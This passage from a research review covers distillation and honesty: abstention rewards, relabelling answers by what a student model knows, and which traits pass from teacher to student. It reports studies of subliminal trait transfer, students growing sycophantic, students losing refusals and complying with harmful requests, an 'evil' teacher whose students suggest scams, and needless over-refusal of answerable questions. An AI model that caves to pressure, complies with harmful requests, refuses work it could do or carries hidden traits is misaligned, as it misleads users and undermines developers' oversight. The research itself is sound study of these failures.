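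Developers can also reward a model for abstaining at the right time. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The training compares several attempts at the same question and favours the right answers if there are any. If some attempts are wrong and the rest abstain, it favours abstaining. With a simpler reward that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions, the models soon stopped abstaining.

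The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, answered without documents. The last column is the remainder.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
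| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half, while the share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. In the setting where models could consult documents, Wei and colleagues also examined questions that hardly any method got right. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these and got the other 15.5% wrong, while some other models answered nearly all of them wrong.

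The reward for abstaining determines how sure the model should be before it answers. If it is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so it should answer when that exceeds the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried three values of this reward on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with documents available.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer when the chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
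|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results moved in the direction expected from the arithmetic. A developer of a medical assistant might well choose the last row, even though Wei and colleagues prefer the middle one.

TruthRL started from ordinary chat models, so it doesn't show how well the reward would correct a student that has just learned a stronger teacher's confident manner. Such a student may first need the examples of abstention that Goldberg suggested. Like CaOPD, TruthRL needs questions with known answers.

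Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions it had missed in all 256 attempts before training. This brought no improvement. They think the model's knowledge changed during training, which made the list of unknown questions out of date.

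## Does it help to select or relabel the teacher's answers by what the student knows?

Matching the training answers to the student's knowledge reduces false statements, in some experiments by a lot. But the student usually also declines questions it could have answered, or writes much shorter answers. Most of the evidence comes from answers that people or the student wrote, so we have to infer how well the methods would work on a stronger teacher's answers. Other methods select the teacher answers that a particular student can learn from most easily. These improve accuracy, but the main studies haven't measured their effect on honesty.

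### Testing the student before training

Before training, the developer has the student answer each training question several times and uses the share of correct answers to estimate how likely the student is to get that question right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also uses this approach. The developer can then keep the teacher's answer, hedge it, shorten it, replace it with "I don't know", or drop it entirely.

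Here are four questions that a student answers correctly in 10, 6, 1 and 0 of 10 attempts.

| Right attempts | Question | Teacher's answer | What the student could train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | William Shakespeare. | The same answer |
| 6 of 10 | When did the Suez Canal open? | It opened on 17 November 1869. | "Probably in 1869." |
| 1 of 10 | Which river flows past Maseru? | The Caledon. | "I'm not sure, but it may be the Caledon", or "I don't know" |
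| 0 of 10 | Where was a certain minor painter born? | She was born in Lyon. | "I don't know", or nothing |

Dropping an answer has a different effect from replacing it with an abstention. When Gekhman and colleagues dropped the unknown examples, their models still answered every question because they had not been trained on any examples of abstention.

The threshold for answering determines how many right answers the student gives up to avoid wrong ones. The next table assumes that training leaves the four success rates unchanged and that the student declines exactly the questions whose success rates are below the threshold.

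| Answer if right in at least | Questions answered | Expected right answers | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 of 10 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 of 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 avoids 0.9 wrong answers and loses only 0.1 right ones. Raising it to 9 avoids another 0.4 wrong answers but loses 0.6 right ones. As with TruthRL's rewards, the best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. A threshold of 10% makes sense only if the harm is a ninth of the good, and 90% only if it is nine times the good.

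Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the student's success rate. A student with a true success rate of 10% on a question will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so the developer will often label such a question as unknown. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, a student that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so a threshold of 1 in 10 would label nearly all of these questions as known.

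The test also needs an answer key. If the developer uses the teacher's answers as the key, the student will learn to say "I don't know" about something it knows when the teacher is wrong and the student is right.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

A long answer usually mixes things the student knows with things it doesn't. Suppose the teacher writes that a painter came from Lyon, trained in Paris and painted harbour scenes, but the student knows only about the harbour scenes. The developer can split the answer into claims, test the student on each, and merge those that pass into a new answer. The student then trains on "She painted harbour scenes." If no claim passes, the developer substitutes a refusal.

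Asking the student about every claim takes a lot of compute. At ten attempts per claim, a biography with 30 claims would need 300 attempts. It takes less compute to have the student read each claim once and use a probe on the student's activations to predict whether the claim is true.

Reasoning is harder to cut because each step depends on earlier ones. In work by Li, Cao and colleagues, student models got worse at mathematics when they trained on solutions with two-thirds of the steps missing. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) suggests replacing incorrect fragments with the words "Unsure from Here" as an alternative to deleting them. The fragments come from the model's own answers, and the researchers check them against known facts and solutions. With the strictest setting, the share of correct fragments in Llama 3 70B's answers rose from 51% to 87%, but the answers were only 53%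 as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning. Developers can loosen the threshold to keep more detail if they accept more errors.

### Teaching the student when to decline

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, needed only one attempt per question. It compared a base model's answer with the correct one, then trained the model on the correct answer either way, adding "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A single attempt is a crude test, because in the example above the Suez question would get "I am unsure" 40% of the time and the Maseru question would get "I am sure" 10% of the time.

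The R-Tuning paper evaluated models with average precision, which ranks all answers by confidence and is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. It also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it measures a mixture of honesty and accuracy. On MMLU subjects that were not in training, LLaMA 13B scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. On new kinds of question from ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA 7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

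In another version, the model answered each question ten times, and the researchers marked the half with the least consistent answers as unsure. This method needs no answer key, but it would mark a question as sure if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. It beat the one-attempt version in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU. In all 12 comparisons, it also beat an ordinary fine-tuned model that answered each test question ten times and used the agreement as its confidence. Repeated sampling may therefore be worth the extra computation during training, since the developer does it once and the model doesn't have to answer every user's question ten times.

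Zhang, Diao and colleagues also report that LLaMA 13B refused to answer 95.9% of a set of questions with false premises after R-Tuning, compared with 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The test included only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

A month later, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, also measured needless refusals. They sampled ten answers from Llama 2 13B Chat to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and counted a question as known if at least one answer was right. For known questions, the model trained on one of its own right answers, so it had no stronger teacher. For unknown questions, it trained on an apology for not being able to answer.

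They report two refusal rates. Prudence is how often the new model refuses questions that the original model couldn't answer and the new one still doesn't get right. Over-conservativeness is how often the new model refuses questions that the original model got right.

| Training answers | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers to all questions | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
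| Own right answer, or a refusal | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten attempts, with refusals replacing wrong ones | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The model in the last row was trained on a mix of right answers and refusals that matched its own record. For the Suez question, the mix would be six right answers and four refusals. This model declined more unknown questions than any other model in the table, but it also declined almost 16% of the questions it used to get right.

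Training on correct answers to everything did more harm than the table shows. About a quarter of those answers were ones the model could hardly have known. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly, the model trained this way got 87.7% right, while the versions trained to decline all scored above 95%.

The methods differed more on questions about who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, which the model couldn't have known. The version in the third row declined to answer only 34.2% of these and made up authors for the rest, while the version in the last row declined 86.2%. The study didn't test whether confidence phrases such as "I'm fairly confident" matched the model's accuracy, so it provides good evidence about abstention but little about calibration.

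Needless refusals can increase quickly when the training data change. When Yang, Chern and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to the training set for the last method, prudence on MMLU rose from 9.5% to 79.0%, but the model also declined 44.6% of the questions that the original had got right, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. Some of those refusals may have been honest, because the original model could have guessed the right answers. It scored 47.2% on these four-choice questions, so if it either knew an answer or picked at random, more than a third of its right answers were lucky guesses.

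Telling a model in its prompt that it may refuse can work worse than training it. With such a prompt, the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat declined 36.6% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer, compared with 11.4% after training to express its confidence in words.

Refusals also become unnecessary when the student improves during training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) tested this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct only on the MMLU questions it was already best at. Its correctness still rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. Labelling those questions "I don't know" at the start would have trained the model to refuse questions it was learning to answer. A trial run like this can show which labels are likely to become outdated. Testing the student again partway through training would also help, but each test requires another round of sampling.

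In distillation, the developer has to base these labels on which questions the student answers correctly, because the teacher's refusals would be much like the mismatched labels in Kang and colleagues' work.

### Letting the student write the training text

A developer can avoid much of the labelling by having the student write the answers itself, since the student is less likely to include facts it has never learned. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing Llama 2 7B trained on its own biographies with the same model trained on biographies it had written with retrieved documents in its prompt. The model with the documents is in effect a teacher that has information the student lacks. Its biographies are more accurate, but they contain facts that the student can't produce alone.

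The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The score is roughly the percentage of claims that are true.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Score | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with documents when answering | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
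| Fine-tuning on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its more accurate biographies preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

For fine-tuning, the difference is only 2.2 points on 183 people, which is weak evidence. The difference for DPO is much larger. A model trained to prefer the better-informed biographies made 34.9 false claims per biography, even though those biographies were the most accurate texts in the experiment. It probably learned to match their level of detail and had to invent much of it.

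Training a model on its own text has a drawback too, because a base model isn't a very good assistant. Lin and colleagues therefore split the training instructions for a 70B model into those that call for facts and those that don't, such as requests for stories. The model learned from its own answers to the first kind and from people's answers to the second. Compared with training only on people's answers, this reduced false claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, and true claims only from 21.1 to 19.9. On general instructions, a model judge preferred the new model's answers 51.2% of the time, so the model didn't become less helpful. However, the share of true claims didn't improve on one of the other two sets of factual instructions. The study didn't test whether the model's wording became less confident where it was more likely to be wrong.

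*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested the source of the training text separately from the filtering method. The researchers trained three 7B models to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, using text from either Wikipedia or the model being trained. They split the text into claims, filtered these, and merged the remaining ones into new answers. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported, another kept claims that a probe on the model's own activations predicted were true, and a third kept claims at random. The researchers equalised the number of claims across the main conditions because shorter answers tend to be more accurate.

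The table gives the percentage of true claims for Mistral 7B.

| Source of the text | Claims kept | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | The first ones | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia | Those the probe accepts | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| The model itself | Random | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| The model itself | Those Wikipedia supports | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
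| The model itself | Those the probe accepts | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

Training the model on its own claims worked best when its own probe selected them, even though this text was less accurate than the text checked against Wikipedia. Claims that only the probe accepted were usually less detailed, and training on them may have taught the model to stay general when it lacked the details.

The method in the third row is the closest to distillation, since it starts with a better-informed source and removes what the student doesn't seem to know. It improved on the unfiltered Wikipedia text by 7 to 30 points. But the probe was unusable for Llama 2, where it rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies. It also requires some labelled text, which for biographies came from 250 people.

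Much of the improvement over the untrained model comes from writing less. In the best condition, Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 11, the number of true claims fell from about 19 to 8, and the model declined to write 29% of the biographies. Even the random filter, which kept many false claims, raised the share of true ones from 29.6% to 53.4%. The study counts refusals but doesn't test whether they were for the people the model knew least about, so it is a better measure of truthfulness than of knowing when to abstain.

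Learning only from its own text also limits a student. If it knows nothing about a field, it can at best learn to decline every question in that field. The researchers warn that such a student may also decline more often to write about people from groups its pretraining covered poorly.

### Choosing the answer that suits the student

If several teachers have answered the same question correctly, the developer can choose the answer that best fits the student. GRAPE, a method that Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, describe and build on, picks the answer to which the untrained student assigns the highest average log-probability per token:

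$$y^\star = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reasoning is that training on unfamiliar text can make a model forget things and generalise worse. This fits the evidence that small students often learn less from very strong reasoners than from weaker ones. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that this problem was worse for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and usually worse for general models than for mathematics specialists. The paper suggests that students struggle with long reasoning partly because they lack the subject knowledge it relies on.

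Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, developed a more elaborate measure of fit. They collected mathematics answers from 30 teachers and kept only the correct ones. For each answer, they estimated how large a change it would force on the student:

$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \|\mu_A\|^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

Here *d*_A and *d*_Q are the student's average negative log-probabilities for the tokens of the answer and the question. The vectors μ_A and μ_Q are its average internal representations of those tokens, and λ balances the two terms. For each question, the method picks an answer at random from the fifth with the lowest scores. After a round of training, it scores the answers again with the updated student, so the scores don't go out of date the way "I don't know" labels do.

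The 3B Qwen2.5 student averaged 52.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 49.1 for the best rival method. The 0.5B and 7B students gained similar amounts. Scoring also takes little compute, because the student only reads the answers and doesn't write any. For the 3B student, choosing among 30 answers to each of 1,000 questions took 65 seconds.

All six benchmarks measure performance rather than confidence or abstention. Choosing answers that fit the student may also not improve honesty on factual questions. Thirty correct answers about the painter all name Lyon, so choosing among them can't remove a fact the student doesn't know.

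Averaging over tokens can hide a fact the student doesn't know. Suppose the student gives "Lyon" a probability of 1% and every other token 90%. Its average surprise is 1.0 in a five-token answer and 0.2 in a 50-token answer with the same unknown fact. The longer answer counts as a much better fit under GRAPE's rule, although the student knows no more about the painter. A developer who cares about honesty would need to test separately whether the student knows the fact.

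Tiwari and colleagues make selection even more efficient by reusing answers that a teacher wrote during its own reinforcement learning, which developers normally throw away. The teacher's probabilities for these answers are already recorded, and answers with a high probability under the teacher tended to have a high probability under the student too, especially when both came from the same model family. On average, the method did as well in mathematics and coding as ordinary distillation with newly written answers, and it avoided generating 58 million tokens for mathematics alone. It also sorts problems by difficulty, but it measures difficulty by the teacher's success rate, so a problem rated easy may still be far too hard for the student. This study also measured only performance.

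### The case for hard examples

A developer who removes everything the student can't do may also remove the material it would learn the most from. In Kim, Shrestha and colleagues' study, a 1.5B-parameter student trained only on problems it had already solved became more reliable but solved no additional problems, even with many attempts.

*The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested keeping only the examples that the student got wrong, which is nearly the opposite of a knowledge filter. On seven text-based reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.8% after training on all of the teacher's reasoning, 43.9% after training on only the examples it had got wrong, and 44.7% after training on only those the teacher had got right. On WebArena, where a model carries out tasks on websites, training on the examples the student got wrong helped much more, raising its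 score from 22.8% to 27.6%, while keeping only correct teacher answers lowered it to 14.7%. These figures measure accuracy, so we don't know whether the students also became more confident on tasks they still couldn't do.

A developer can make hard problems easier to learn instead of discarding them. *HEAL* (2026) uses changes in entropy to look for points where the teacher's reasoning has reached a dead end, then gives the teacher a hint based on the known solution. It filters out solutions that merely exploit the hint and trains the student on easier material first.

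The case for hard examples is strongest for skills, which, unlike the painter's birthplace, carry over to other problems. A sensible compromise would be to keep hard reasoning problems and relabel isolated facts that the student never gets right. Facts that it gets right some of the time are also worth keeping, since Gekhman and colleagues' models learned most from those. *FLAME* uses a simple version of this compromise by splitting instructions by type, although many real answers combine reasoning with facts.

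### When to add the knowledge instead

Relabelling makes a student more honest about what it doesn't know, but a user who needs the answer still doesn't get it. Zhan and colleagues note that a student can't make up for a missing fact by reasoning longer. If the student will need a large body of stable knowledge, such as the basics of medicine, it is probably better to teach it during pretraining, when the student can see each fact often and in many contexts. Fine-tuning can add fewer facts, especially with Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, which preserved most of what their model already knew.

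Retrieval works better for facts that are rare or change often. In *FLAME*'s biography experiment, the documents helped Llama 2 7B only while it could read them.

If a student will have access to documents when deployed, it should also have them when the developer tests its knowledge. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets the training target by whether the model knows the answer, counting both its own memory and the retrieved text. A student tested without documents would learn to refuse questions that it could have answered by reading them. The student still needs to learn when to refuse, because retrieval doesn't remove every error. Even with documents, Llama 2 7B made about 16 false claims per biography.

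## Which honest or dishonest habits pass from teacher to student?

A student can inherit its teacher's behavior as well as its confident tone. Experiments have shown that both good and bad habits transfer, including sycophancy, refusal, caution about harm and claims about who made the model. Some transfer even through training data with no mention of them. Transfer is usually strong when teacher and student share a base model, and weaker and harder to predict when they don't. We know much less about whether a student inherits a tendency to lie, because few experiments compare what a model represents as true with what it writes.

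### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers give a teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student on these lists, which never mention cats, and then ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

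Their explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, depends on teacher and student starting as the same model. A simplified version goes as follows. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

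$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different base model, because its *J* is different.

Part of the signal can be which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw based on those counts. The resulting lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

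### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues saw little transfer between models with different starting points, which suggested that the teacher and student might need to share a base model. Tang and colleagues tested this with small open models whose developers have released several versions, some differing only in their initial weights or the order of their training data. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase in probability among those students.

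| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

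A shared base model isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference. The last column leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller.

The pattern is similar in larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen teacher that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

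Useful skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student with the same base model was trained on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose to as much as 59.8%, about 33 points above the base model. A Nemotron student trained on the same teacher's answers scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

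Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why some traits pass and others don't. In two open models, they found that the teacher's prompt worked much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learned a similar vector. Students didn't pick up prompts that worked differently. This may also explain why transfer is weaker between different models, since the same vector needn't represent the same thing in another model.

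Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through prose than through lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, for example, reports that positive sentiment about New York City or the UK can pass from one family to another through normal-looking text. Since most imitation data are prose, tests that use number lists may understate the risk for a student whose base model differs from the teacher's.

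### More data can make a trait clearer

In August 2026, a study tested how the amount of data affects transfer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave teachers a favourite animal or plant and trained students on different numbers of their number lists. For each candidate *c*, they measured Δ*c*, the student's preference for it minus that of a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's lists. The trait τ stands out if its margin is positive:

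$$\Gamma_\tau = \Delta_\tau - \max_{c \neq \tau} \Delta_c$$

The teacher's preferred animal stood out in students of 2 of 16 teachers with 1,000 examples, and 14 of 16 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 of 16 with 100,000. Smaller datasets often produced a related preference, so a student whose teacher preferred tigers might favour lions. A developer who checks a small pilot model could therefore miss a trait that appears in the full-sized run.

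Dong and colleagues also told a teacher to be evil and trained students only on lists of numbers it generated. Model judges rated 2.0% of the control student's answers to open questions as unsafe. For the evil teacher's students, the rate was 10.7% with 10,000 examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000, and human annotators gave similar ratings. When asked for a way to make a quick buck, the student with the most data suggested online scams. Recommending a scam isn't the same as lying to the user, so this is better evidence of inherited malice than of inherited deception. Students also picked up a benign trait, getting better at mathematics as they trained on more lists from a teacher that had trained on school mathematics.

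How strongly a trait passes to the student depends on the number of different examples. When Dong and colleagues fixed the training set at 60,000 rows and varied only how many were unique, students trained on more unique rows showed the trait more strongly. Transfer through soft labels takes far less text. In on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000.

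### Sycophancy and admitting error

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stick to correct answers when challenged. They asked models 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected with lines such as "That's wrong!" They counted a model as sycophantic when it switched to a wrong answer.

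OLMo-3-7B gave in 12% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO. In about half of the DPO data, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Developers pair models like this because the larger one usually writes better answers, but here it also gave in 22.5 times as often. A student trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the small model's answers, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

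Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. DPO trains on the difference between two teachers, so it can amplify a habit that differs between them. Plain imitation of the preferred answers caused less than half of the increase, so it carries a smaller risk of sycophancy than DPO, though still a real one.

The swapped labels show that resistance to pressure can pass to the student too, but they aren't a practical remedy because they teach the student to prefer a much weaker model's answers. The test also includes only questions the model first got right, so a model that never changed its mind would score perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the student would give way when the user is right, as an honest student should.

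The test comes closer than most to measuring deception, because the model had just given the right answer. But the objection may have changed which answer the model favoured, in which case the model wasn't concealing anything.

An earlier study, *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025), reports that 250 number lists were enough to make a GPT-2 student sycophantic 94% of the time. This is weak evidence because GPT-2 is a very limited model and the automatic judge relied on text similarity, which is a poor way to tell agreement from correction.

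*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found that students of teachers trained to hide a habit admitted to it more often than the teachers did.

### Refusal and caution about harm

The students in Gudibande and colleagues' study learned to refuse abusive requests from refusals they could see in the data. A student can also lose this habit without seeing a single harmful request. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened refusal in two chat models by altering their activations. They then had the altered models answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts and trained unaltered copies on the answers. They measured the share of the damage that passed on:

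$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's compliance} - \text{control student's compliance}}{\text{altered teacher's compliance} - \text{original teacher's compliance}}$$

At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so τ was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. The Llama 2 student was more resistant. When its teacher complied with 45% of requests, the student complied with only 5%. The student's rate reached 25–33% only once the teacher complied with nearly everything. Teacher and student always shared a base model in these experiments, so the results probably overestimate transfer between other pairs.

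In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested students with different base models and looked for good habits as well as bad ones. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a business goal, and another to avoid them. Both copies and the original then answered science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often each model chose the safer option in new business scenarios that involved a risk to people.

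| Model | Harm-accepting version | Original version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B teacher | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The good habit of avoiding harm passed to students at least as readily as the bad one, relative to how much the teacher had changed. The harm-avoiding teacher was 5.7 points more cautious than the original teacher, but its students were 13 and 7 points more cautious than the original teacher's students. Some of the students' increase was general caution, because they also gave up business goals more often when only property was at risk.

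On-policy distillation had less even effects. Training on the harm-accepting teacher's scores lowered caution by 6 to 7 points, while training on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores raised it by 0.3 points in the Qwen student and 3 in Granite. Transfer from a second family of teachers, based on Mistral, was also weaker and varied by student, and it was hardly visible in Granite.

### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

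*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, July 2026) found no transfer at all. The researchers, at the finance-model company CTGT, used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. This Chinese model avoids or softens answers on politically sensitive subjects. They paired each sensitive question about China with a similar one about another country, such as a question about the Great Leap Forward famine with one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies rated how censored each answer was, from 0 to 100.

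| Model | China-sensitive questions | Matched controls | Average gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on the teacher's financial reasoning | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The student got better at financial reasoning but didn't become more evasive about China. The result was similar when Yu and colleagues added 76 pairs about economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at Chinese village banks.

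CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. Alongside the findings, it promotes its own finance models, including models from the experiment, and customers may worry about what a Chinese teacher model has passed on. The company has released its questions, code and models, so others can check the work.

The conditions also made transfer unlikely. Teacher and student had different base models, and the training covered only finance, where the teacher would rarely have had a reason to censor itself. A teacher that censors one subject may write about bond yields much like any other model, whereas a teacher with a preference for cats may carry it into every list it writes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that narrow training on an unrelated topic passes on little censorship, but it provides little evidence about broad imitation of the same teacher.

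*R1dacted* (2025) shows how much the topics in the training data matter. Researchers collected 10,030 questions that DeepSeek-R1 censored and asked them of the six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. These students censored only 0.15–0.30% of the questions. The researchers then trained their own student on 1,000 reasoning examples plus censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the student censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and also became more evasive on other sensitive subjects. Its mathematics and science scores hardly fell, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks wouldn't have noticed the censorship.

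### Students that name the wrong maker

As with copied confidence, a student can make a false statement by repeating an honest one from its teacher, such as Claude's "I was made by Anthropic." A student can also learn to make this claim from text that never contains it.

The forum study *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known models and removed any that mentioned a model or its maker. It then trained the OLMo-3-32B base model on one model's answers at a time. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, OLMo identified itself as Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on answers by people. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the rate at which it claimed to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

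The effect probably comes from an association learned in pretraining. Recent web text contains many chatbot answers, often near the chatbot's name, so a base model can learn which name goes with which style. To test this, the researchers rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" language without formatting. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of three students. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its 66 points, so something besides surface style must also matter. The study used one training run per condition and 22 identity questions, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

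Dong and colleagues produced mistaken identities with much more restricted data. They told a Qwen teacher that it was another model, removed all model names from its output and trained a Gemma student on the filtered text. The student ranked the assigned identity first after 50,000 examples when that identity was Llama or Mistral, and after 100,000 when it was Claude or GPT.

A student model can learn to falsely claim to be its teacher without adopting the rest of the teacher's behavior. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time, but it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Claude hedged in all five of its own.

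A false name also doesn't prove that a model learned from the company it names. Training OLMo on human-written answers raised how often it claimed to be GPT from 25.6% to 45.5%. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misstate their maker mostly name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which are also the names one would expect a model to guess from web text. The error can still mislead users. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that claim another model's abilities or direct users to another service's documentation.

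### Why filtering may not be enough

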